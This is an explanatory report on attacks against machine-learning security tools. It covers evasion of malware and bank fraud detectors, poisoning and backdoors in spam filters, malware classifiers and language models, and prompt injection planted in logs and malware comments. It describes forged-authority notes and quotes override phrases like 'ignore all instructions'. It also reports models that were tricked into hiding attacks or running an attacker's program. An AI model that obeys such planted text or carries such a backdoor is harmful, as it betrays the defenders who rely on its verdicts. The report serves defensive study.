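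The retest is good evidence that Cylance fixed this particular weakness, but it is more doubtful that it fixed the general one. CERT expected the fix to make similar attacks more laborious, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on other fields, such as face recognition, where people had fooled neural networks, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. The 88.54% figure comes from one version of one product in 2019 and doesn't indicate the miss rate of antivirus software in 2026.

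### What has to keep working

An image classifier is an easy target partly because almost any small change to a picture leaves a valid picture, so attackers can use the gradient to adjust every pixel. Malware is harder to alter because one wrong change can stop a program from running. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) calls problems of this kind "constrained applications" and says that adapting image attacks to them is seriously challenging. It also notes that most attacks were developed against static systems, whereas many real systems, including banks' fraud detectors, process a continuous stream of data.

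These constraints rule out most possible changes, but the attacker needs only one that is both allowed and effective. The Cylance attack worked because the model gave great weight to text even if the program never used it, so malware authors could change that text freely without affecting what the program did.

A detector that relies on behaviour gives the attacker less freedom. Ransomware has to encrypt files, so the attacker can't avoid detection by removing the encryption. The attacker can still encrypt more slowly, or do it while the company runs its backups. Either change may fool the detector, but slower encryption gives the defender more time, and waiting for backups limits when the attack can happen.

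### Six fraud detectors and a stand-in

Payments are even more constrained. The money has to reach an account that the fraudster can empty, and the bank compares each payment with the customer's history. It calculates features such as the customer's total spending over the past 30 days, the average payment, and whether the recipient is new. Raising the amount changes several of these at once. An algorithm borrowed from image attacks might find a combination of values that the detector would pass but that no actual payment could produce.

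Carminati, Santini and colleagues got around this in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) by working with whole payments. Their simulated attacker first trains a stand-in for the bank's fraud detector. The attacker then invents possible payments, calculates each one's features from the customer's history, and runs them through the stand-in. Only the payments that pass are sent to the bank, so the bank doesn't see most of the failures.

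The data came from a large banking group and included about 549,000 payments from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. All were genuine, so the researchers and the bank's experts added artificial frauds modelled on real schemes. They used the later data to train six detectors, including Banksealer, which the bank was using. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

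In the setting closest to a real outsider's situation, the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector but had an older set of payments and one month of the victim's history, which malware on the victim's device could supply. The attacker tried three plans, ranging from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five payments of €15,000. The ranges below cover all three.

| Detector | Ordinary artificial frauds missed | Attacker's payments missed | Victims for whom the bank noticed an attack |
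|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The first column matters because a high evasion rate may only mean that the detector was poor to begin with. Banksealer missed most of the ordinary artificial frauds too, so the attacker's methods made little difference. The researchers kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated payments from foreign countries as suspicious. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, better shows the effect of evasion. It missed about 4% of the ordinary frauds and about 60% of the attacker's. The two sets of frauds differed in amounts and timing, so the comparison is only approximate.

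The last column is more encouraging for the bank. To take a large sum from one customer, the attacker had to get several payments through, and one alarm could expose them all. With the random forest, the bank detected at least 68% of attacks, and Carminati and colleagues doubt that many criminals would accept that risk. They also note that banks guard the data needed to train a stand-in.

Repeated payments helped the bank less than they might have, though. Under the 20-payment plan, the attacker sent an average of about 12 payments per victim, and the neural network missed 85% of them. If those misses had been independent, the bank would have noticed about 85% of the attacks, but it noticed 44%. The number of payments varied between victims, which may explain part of the gap, but payments that suit one customer's habits also seem to get through together.

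Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped the attacker little. The neural network missed 85–93% of payments from an attacker who knew how the bank calculated its features, compared with 85–89% from one who knew nothing. But an attacker with an exact copy of the detector could check every payment before sending it, and every payment they sent got through.

Even then, the choice of detector made a large difference to the losses. Against the random forest, the attacker had to abandon more than 60% of the planned payments because the copy would have flagged them. Under the plan with the largest payments, the attacker stole about €7.7 million from 320 customers, compared with €23.2 million when the bank used logistic regression. Both detectors missed every fraudulent payment the attacker made, so comparing them by the share of fraud missed would hide a difference of over €15 million in losses.

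These figures are based on artificial frauds, decade-old payments and a single banking group. They show how an attacker can evade a fraud detector, but not how often this would succeed against a bank's current system.

### When a success carries over

An attacker with a stand-in depends on transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. Carminati and colleagues found that transfer can depend heavily on how the attacker made the input. As a comparison, they ran three image-style attacks, which used a neural network's gradients to alter the calculated features of frauds directly. The best of the three fooled the neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds got past a random forest trained on the same data. Even that result assumed an insider who could feed made-up features straight into the bank's system.

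Whole payments chosen with the stand-in transferred far better, although the target models often used different features and different data. A plausible reason is that those payments resembled the customer's normal spending, so any sensible model would score them as less suspicious. The image-style attacks had exploited quirks of one neural network that the random forest didn't share. But both datasets came from the same bank, so the experiment didn't test whether a stand-in trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank's detector.

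A method for finding inputs that fool one detector can also work on others, even when the inputs themselves don't. The game's text exploited a bias in Cylance's model, and there was no obvious reason to expect the same bias in other antivirus products. But CERT warned that the researchers' method for finding features to manipulate would probably work on other products that rely on machine learning.

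Attacks on image classifiers do less well against commercial cloud services than published results suggest, according to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*. Those results include success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

### Whether real attackers bother

Much of this research concerns attackers more sophisticated than the ones defenders usually face. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use the methods researchers study. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from gradient-based attacks.

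They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for fake websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to review them by hand. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks that still worked.

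This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but it can't reveal much about the most skilled ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page crafted well enough that the detector confidently labeled it harmless. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later papers take much the same view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against detectors that monitor network traffic, because outsiders can't see the model and usually can't query it. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require neither kind of access. The paper has a stake in this conclusion, which it uses to support a defence that avoids the overhead of most others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a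 Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who computes no gradients. It assumes that this attacker would search much as a gradient-based one does, but would pick changes at random and keep the best. On this view, a gradient only makes it more efficient to find a weakness that already exists.

Another reason for optimism, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, is that attackers have to beat a whole system and not just one model. Facebook's spam defences, for example, have several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. Deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer would struggle to work out which change had helped.

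The sceptical evidence suggests that defenders shouldn't spend heavily on resisting tiny, mathematically optimised changes while old tricks still work. Apruzzese and colleagues reasonably argue that a defence can be worth having even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

But attackers have little reason to use sophisticated methods when simple ones succeed, so the simplicity of their attacks is very little evidence of how robust the detectors are. Skylight's researchers described themselves as "not AI experts", and their attack needed no gradients. If a vendor blocks the easy methods, some attackers will give up and others will put in the effort to use harder ones. The attacks defenders see today therefore depend partly on how easy today's detectors are to fool.

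The effort that the harder routes take also depends on who attempts them. In a 2021 contest, entrants altered phishing pages to get them past machine-learning detectors without changing how the pages looked. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes ten pages and seven models, so the maximum was 70 successes. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team made only 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more of their own time.

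Researchers rarely count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort. An estimate based only on queries would treat a week of expert work as free. It would also miss the effect of AI agents that can do some of that work for a few dollars. Such agents became available to criminals after Apruzzese and colleagues had collected their evidence.

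## Corrupting the data a defender learns from

In Lowd and Meek's experiments, retraining was the best response to altered spam. But a filter that retrains on recent mail learns partly from spammers' messages, and spammers can write some of those to mislead it. Corrupting the data a system learns from is called poisoning.

### Where outsiders can write to the loop

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies usually retrain deployed malware detectors. Anyone can upload a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, which runs several antivirus engines on it and labels it malicious or harmless. Security companies acquire these labelled files and often add a smaller set that their own staff have checked. They extract features from all the files, train a new model and send it to customers.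 Then they collect more files and repeat the process.

An attacker can add data to this loop by uploading files. The attacker can't choose the labels, which come from the antivirus engines, or tamper with the company's own files. But the company can't closely inspect every upload, because a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files.

Some systems add a step that chooses which new files to learn from. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study one such system in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A second model, called a drift detector, picks the files that least resemble the existing training data. Analysts label those files and the company adds them to the training set. This is a sensible way to find new kinds of malware, but attackers may be able to get their own files chosen by making them unusual.

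Mail filters can be even more exposed, because users supply many of the training labels when they report messages as spam or not spam. A spammer with enough accounts can therefore both write messages and label them.

Some poisoning makes the whole system worse, until its owner stops trusting it or switches it off. A backdoor is more selective. It leaves the system working normally except on inputs that carry a mark the attacker has chosen, such as an unusual combination of file properties. If F is the detector that clean data would have produced and F′ is the backdoored one, the attacker wants

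F′(x) = F(x) for every input x without the mark

F′(x) = harmless for every malicious input x with the mark

Unlike evasion, a backdoor changes what a detector has learned. A backdoored detector behaves as its developers intend on every input they are likely to try, but does what the attacker wants on inputs containing the attacker's marker, and the attacker decides when those appear. This seriously undermines the assumption that testing before release shows whether a system behaves acceptably.

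### Making a spam filter useless

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the organisation always correctly labelled the attacker's messages as spam.

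SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / [ N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w) ]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and genuine messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word w. A score near 1 counts as evidence of spam. Suppose a project's name appears in 10 of 5,000 genuine messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the name, its score rises to 0.91. (SpamBayes also pulls scores towards a neutral value when it has little evidence about a word.) The labels are all correct, but the filter now treats the project's name as evidence of spam, although it had previously appeared only in genuine mail.

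An attacker who doesn't know the project's name can still include it by filling each message with a huge number of different words. Nelson and colleagues tried this with 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail. They say most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. If users switch it off, all the spam gets through.

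The attack was less subtle than one might think from the 1% figure. When the attacker's messages made up 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though probably not one with shorter messages.

They also tested a focused attack, which tries to block one message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker added 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the target. The filter then classified 60% of the targets differently, but only 20 were tested. Since the attack needn't affect other mail, the organisation might never notice that a bid was missing.

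Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by giving it false labels. Google's Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly flagged large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them succeeded, but they show that interest in poisoning extends beyond researchers. By contrast, Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign that criminals use gradients.

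### Backdoors in malware detectors

Severi and colleagues built their backdoors by adding a mark to harmless programs. The antivirus engines would correctly label these programs harmless, and a detector trained on enough of them would learn to treat the mark as strong evidence that a file is safe. The attacker could then put the same mark on malware to get it past the detector.

The experiment used a public dataset with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. The table shows how a detector based on decision trees performed after 1% of its training files, or 6,000, were poisoned. Without poisoning, it caught all the malware in the test.

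| What the attacker could do | Marked malware still caught |
|---|---|
| Set any feature to any value found in harmless files | Under 3% |
| Change only 17 features that a general tool could alter | 56% |
| Change those 17, with a mark that resembles ordinary software | 83% |
| Do the same with a stand-in model and a fifth of the training data | About 89% |

People are most likely to remember the first row, but it assumes an attacker who can edit a file's features without worrying about whether the program still runs. The other rows are more realistic and show a much weaker attack. Even then, when the researchers ran the altered malware in an isolated test environment, only 61–66% of the successfully marked files were still malicious. Attackers can tolerate some of these failures because they can discard broken files before releasing the rest.

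A detector that misses 44% of marked malware is still seriously compromised, and its owner would have had little warning. In the unrestricted attacks on this detector, accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms barely changed. The method also worked on detectors for other kinds of file. With 1.5% of its training data poisoned, a detector for malicious PDFs caught only 21% of those that were marked.

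Yang and colleagues report even higher success rates of 87–100% against a malware classifier on its own, using their largest permitted marks. However, the poisoning may have contributed little to these rates, because the same kind of mark, at the same size, got about 95–100% of malware past an unpoisoned classifier.

The more interesting finding is that adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack harder. To succeed, marked malware had to fool the classifier and also avoid being among the unusual files that the drift detector sent to analysts. Some drift detectors learn to compress each file into a short summary and then reconstruct it, so they have to tell similar files apart. As the number of poisoned files grew, the detector ran out of room near the centre of the harmless group and moved marked files further out, where they looked suspicious. The test gave the attacker a large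 advantage, because every file added in retraining was the attacker's.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public web text, and anyone can publish on the web. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount to plant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), generally giving larger models more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%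 of the training text.

This result about quantity is important, but the behaviour was very narrow. The models learned to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors for "low-stakes behaviors". A triage assistant that wrote gibberish about an alert would probably attract an analyst's attention, which most intruders want to avoid. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

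A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to install the backdoor. This could matter more for defensive AI than the web-text result, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own security alerts is using text that intruders partly wrote.

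*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch, aiming to make them download and run an attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read, it did so on 10.5%.

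These results needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000. In single runs with the rare string, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. So a few hundred documents can implant some behaviour in a large model, but there is little reason yet to think they could reliably make a finished agent run hostile commands.

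It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13% in their smallest model to 52% and then 93% in the larger ones. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which used public discussions to make models favour one answer over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning often touches on a model's general preferences but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it is less likely to undo the backdoor, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

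### How quickly to retrain

Most malware detectors need retraining, even if learning from outsiders is risky. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. A detector that is never retrained falls further behind with each revision.

Companies don't have to retrain malware classifiers constantly to keep them accurate. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), classifiers retrained only when the data appeared to have changed were much more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule. A company could therefore retrain less often and spend more time checking each batch of training data, although the comparison measured accuracy, not resistance to poisoning.

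Checking training data for poisoned mail delays a spam filter's response to new attacks. If the filter retrains weekly, a new spam campaign runs for an average of three and a half days before the next update. Daily retraining cuts that average to half a day, but poisoned mail also takes effect sooner, and staff have at most a day to find it. Holding each batch for an extra week would give staff more time, but the filter would then miss the new campaign for another week.

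A defender also has to decide how much old data to keep. According to *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on new files often gets worse at classifying older ones. Discarding old data can also make poisoning easier. A spammer's 101 messages are 1% of a training set of about 10,000, but they would be about 9% of a week's mail if the organisation otherwise received 1,000 messages. However, a company that keeps all its data also keeps any poison it failed to find.

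### What the checks catch

Provenance checks trace where each training example came from. Bursztein recommends preventing a few users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the data, for instance by giving less weight to each user's later reports. This should help against a spammer who makes thousands of reports from a few accounts. But Bursztein also notes that limits on each account's activity have fuelled a black market in accounts, so a cap may raise an attacker's costs without stopping the attack. Caps on share don't help against 250 planted web documents, because they are a negligible part of the data. A filter that removed 90% of an attacker's documents would still let through 250 if the attacker planted 2,500.

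Companies can also look for poison in the data itself. Severi and colleagues tried an isolation forest, a method that looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. It found all 6,000 poisoned files in the attack that had left the detector catching 56% of marked malware, and retraining without them raised the figure to 99%. The company would also have discarded about 11,000 harmless files. Against the mark designed to resemble ordinary software, the method found only 204 of the 6,000, but that disguise also weakened the attack, since the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying it. The method also had to focus on the 32 most important features, and it found only about 1% of the poison when it used every feature.

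Held-out tests measure a new model on examples left out of its training data. Bursztein recommends a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before release. Such a test would easily catch the SpamBayes attack that affected 36% of genuine mail. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the test set wouldn't contain the mark that triggers it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same as a clean model on standard ability tests, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3%.

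Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test on individual messages by training small filters with and without each one and measuring the harm to genuine mail. In a preliminary experiment, the test caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam, because that attack was aimed at a message that hadn't arrived yet. Each filter had only 20 training messages, so one bad message had an unusually large effect.

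Staged release means exposing a new model to real traffic before relying on it fully. Bursztein suggests running the old and new models on the same traffic and comparing their verdicts, or giving the new model only a fraction of the traffic at first. He gives no figures for how much poisoning this catches. Staged release should reveal a broad change, such as a sudden increase in blocked mail. It could also reveal a backdoor if malware carrying its trigger arrived during the trial, because the old model would flag files that the new one passed. But an attacker who expects a trial can wait until it ends before sending that malware.

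## Planting instructions and false claims in the evidence

The spam filters and malware detectors described so far turn their input into numbers. A sentence in a file can change the score they produce, but they can't follow it as an instruction. A language model can, and attackers have started planting text for it to read. Some of this text is prompt injection, which is meant to be treated by the model as an instruction, and some of it lies about the material it appears in.

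### Orders and evidence in one stream

The developers of a triage assistant write a prompt that tells the model to act as a security analyst and classify each log entry. When an entry arrives, software pastes it after the prompt, and the model receives both as one sequence of text. Markers usually show where the developers' part ends, and training teaches the model to give that part priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and the software doesn't enforce it, so a suitably worded log entry can sometimes override it.

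Outsiders can write to logs without breaking in. A web server records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a login page records the usernames people tried, including ones that don't exist. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a company's own systems deliver an attacker's text by recording it automatically, whereas someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that a model will retrieve the page. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

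SQL injection, a common attack, exploits an older version of the same weakness. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately. Language models have no equally firm way to separate instructions from other text, but designers can limit what a manipulated model can do.

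### Obeying and believing

Suppose a malicious file contains a sentence that orders any AI reading it to report the file as clean. A model that complies has dropped its principals' task and taken up the attacker's. If the sentence instead describes the file as a harmless backup tool, a model that passes the file for that reason is still doing its task, but it has believed a lie. ("Believed" here means only that the claim changed the verdict.)

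Both failures produce the same verdict, but they need different remedies. Log entries have no legitimate reason to contain orders for the analyst, so a model could ignore every order it finds there and lose almost nothing. It can't ignore every claim, because evidence consists largely of claims. File names, code comments and account names are usually accurate, and an analyst who disregarded them would raise many more false alarms. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop a model from believing a false claim, because the claim would be part of the data.

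Attackers can combine planted instructions with false claims. A planted note might claim to come from the head of the security team and tell the model to close the alert. A model that complies is obeying someone it takes to be its principal, so making it more loyal to its principals wouldn't help unless it could also tell who wrote the note.

### Forged authority in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each test used 200 artificial logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They planted text in every malicious log, in a field that an outsider could control. They assumed the attacker had no account on the company's systems and knew that some language model would read the logs, but not what its prompt contained.

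The model had to classify logs, summarise them and recommend a response. In classification, the attacker succeeded if the model called a malicious log harmless. In summarising, the attacker succeeded if the summary followed the planted text, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that all was well. In recommending a response, the attacker succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

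The researchers tested four kinds of text against four levels of protection on three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. The unprotected model received the log with little more than a job title. "Labels" marked each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. "Labels and filter" also removed suspicious phrases before the model saw them. "Labels and fixed answers" left the phrases in but restricted the output to a few set answers.

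Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious log classified as harmless, even by the unprotected model. On the other tasks, they succeeded at most 15% of the time. Commands made to look like encoded data always failed. The other two kinds worked much better. One falsely claimed authority, for instance by posing as a note from a security administrator. The other imitated the log's format, so that the entry seemed to end and be followed by an official finding. The table shows how often each succeeded.

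| Task and planted text | No protection | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated format | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
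| Recommendation, imitated format | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang report no results for malicious logs without planted text. But the commands that looked like encoded data never succeeded, so the model evidently recognised these attacks easily when nothing misled it.

The misleading summaries behind the 96% result would be hard for a security team to notice. Nearly all of them omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than labelling it harmless outright, so a check that looked only for wrong labels would have missed them.

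The published example of false authority contains both a claim that the entry is on an approved list and an order to mark it harmless, so we can't tell how much of the 68% is due to the claim and how much to the order. But orders alone had no effect on the classifier, so the forged source probably accounts for most of the effect.

Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. Two of the four kinds hardly ever worked, so these averages understate the risk from an attacker who knows which kinds to use. An attacker who used only the two effective kinds would have succeeded about 50% of the time against the unprotected model and 24% against fixed answers. One who also knew which of the two suited each task would have reached 68% and 30%. The filter would have limited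 that attacker to 26%, slightly better than fixed answers, although a gap this small could be chance.

Adding protection sometimes made the classifier easier to fool. False authority fooled it 15% of the time with labels alone but 33% of the time with labels and fixed answers, a larger difference than the margin of error of seven to nine points would easily explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest, but didn't test, that forged authority leads the model to answer "harmless" more often when it has only a few answers to choose from.

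The researchers scored each log separately, but a real intrusion usually leaves several entries. If an intrusion left five entries and the planted text had an independent 68% chance of hiding each one, all five would stay hidden about 15% of the time. As with the fraudulent payments, the misses would probably cluster, which would make the real figure higher.

These numbers come from one small, ageing model reading artificial logs. Real logging software cuts entries short and reformats them, which might help or hurt an attacker. The model had no tools to do things such as search other logs or isolate a laptop, and the attacker couldn't revise the text after seeing a result. Pandey and Bhujang expect a model with tools to be more exposed.

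Findings about prompt injection also go out of date quickly. The researchers built a simple simulator of an AI analyst, based on earlier published work. It predicted that crude commands would hide 92% of malicious logs from an unprotected classifier, but the actual figure was 0%.

### Reassurance in small and large doses

A test by the internet company Cloudflare comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. Cloudflare runs customers' small programs, called Workers, on its servers and has to find the abusive ones. In March 2026 its staff found a script padded with thousands of lines of comments in several languages, all assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. (Comments are notes in a program that the computer skips when running it.) The comments were mostly claims about the code, with no order to return a particular verdict.

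Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test in which its researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed were malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for disguising internet traffic. The researchers scattered between one and 1,000 comments through each script and asked seven unnamed models whether it was malicious, making 18,400 requests in all.

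| Comments as a share of the file | Abusive scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare interprets this to mean that a little reassurance nudges a model towards "harmless", while a lot looks like fraud. This is plausible, since honest programmers have little reason to insist hundreds of times that their code is safe. However, file size may explain much of the pattern. Twenty comments make up a large part of a short script and a negligible part of a huge one, so the "under 1%" row must contain a disproportionate number of huge scripts, and the bottom rows must consist mainly of small ones. Even with no comments added, the models detected 94% of scripts under 100 kilobytes but only 17.6% of scripts over 3 megabytes.

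A fairer comparison uses the same 100 scripts with and without comments. In Cloudflare's results for this comparison, the average detection rate across the seven models barely changes when each script gains 20 comments, going from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments it rises to 74.6%. So large amounts of reassurance did backfire, but by much less than it appears from the table.

The effect of the comments varied widely between models. Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but raised another's from 65% to 75%, and 1,000 comments raised the second model's rate to 91%. A third cheap model detected 68% of scripts containing 1,000 English comments but 82% when the comments were in Russian. None of the three flagship models did worse with 20 comments, though their detection rates had started at only 61–67%.

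The model that fell from 90% had been the best of the seven on unaltered scripts, much as the better of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters was the easier to fool. Even after the drop, the model did about as well as most of the others.

Cloudflare included no harmless scripts, so the detection rates near 99% don't measure false alarms. Many legitimate programs now contain notes for AI coding assistants. A model that treats any text addressed to an AI as a sign of malice would flag some of them. Cloudflare warns against penalising honest developers for overeager documentation.

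A large file size hid abuse far better than reassuring comments did. A third of the scripts were over 3 megabytes, often because they included large libraries of legitimate code, and the detection rate for these stayed between 12% and 18% with or without a few comments. This is partly because models can only process a limited amount of text at once. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts to fit, so a model may sometimes never have received the abusive part. But models also missed abusive code when the whole file fit, apparently because so much harmless code surrounded it.

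Some attackers have pursued the same effect more crudely, with bulk text that doesn't require the model to obey or believe anything. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) describes a malicious software package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times to use up a model's context window.

The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. GPT-4o mini is two years old, and Cloudflare published its results in April, before the newest flagship models came out.

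### What malware authors have written

Malware in circulation already contains text of this kind. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports a survey by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In test runs, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

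The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a two-line comment addressed to AI systems. The first line is an instruction, telling them they needn't analyse the file, and the second is a claim that the file only does some harmless arithmetic. The script contains no such arithmetic, so a model that checked the claim against the code would find it false. Over the next 15 months the same comment appeared, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate authors. Some later malware is more elaborate and contains text tailored to particular models.

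A 35% success rate would be poor for most attack tools, but this one takes almost no effort to add, so even a small improvement in the odds could justify a line of text. The main drawback is that the text might give the malware away.

Fetterman emphasizes that risk. Malware authors usually hide what their programs do by encrypting or scrambling the code. They can't scramble a message to a language model in the same way, because the model has to be able to read it. He concludes that the text is always visible and therefore always detectable. In *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter published the same day, Cadieux (2026) advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious in themselves.

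This is an advantage for defenders, and Cloudflare's results support it, since several models became more suspicious when there was a lot of reassurance. But a defender may still miss text it could detect. A command addressed to an AI stands out in a program, whereas a forged administrator's note may not stand out in a log, because real administrators write notes too. Pandey and Bhujang's filter for suspicious phrases cut the success rate of imitated formats in summaries from 75% to 27%, but it didn't reduce the success of false authority in classification.

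The way Talos collects its samples also favours its conclusion. Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, explains that the group's search tool searches text strings and other information about files without running them. One of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI systems. This kind of search will find blunt messages but can easily miss a false claim that reads like an ordinary comment, so the survey can't show that every planted message is as conspicuous as the ones it found.

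### Intent and damage

The field evidence on intent is fairly strong. A comment has no effect when a program runs, so an author who addresses one to AI systems presumably expects an AI to read it. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays an analysis of spyware that began with fake system instructions, apparently written for AI tools that read the beginning of a file. The attackers in this campaign plainly tried to make models obey them. According to ITmedia, the security company StepSecurity found text telling models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

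States may also be interested. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against targets in Ukraine. The security company ESET, which found the script, thinks a comment in it was meant to make a model refuse to continue, which is a different kind of manipulation. But the comment suggests that the group expected its targets to use AI. ITmedia reports that the group's malware checked for conventional analysis tools in another recent attack, so the comment fits the group's wider habit of evading inspection.

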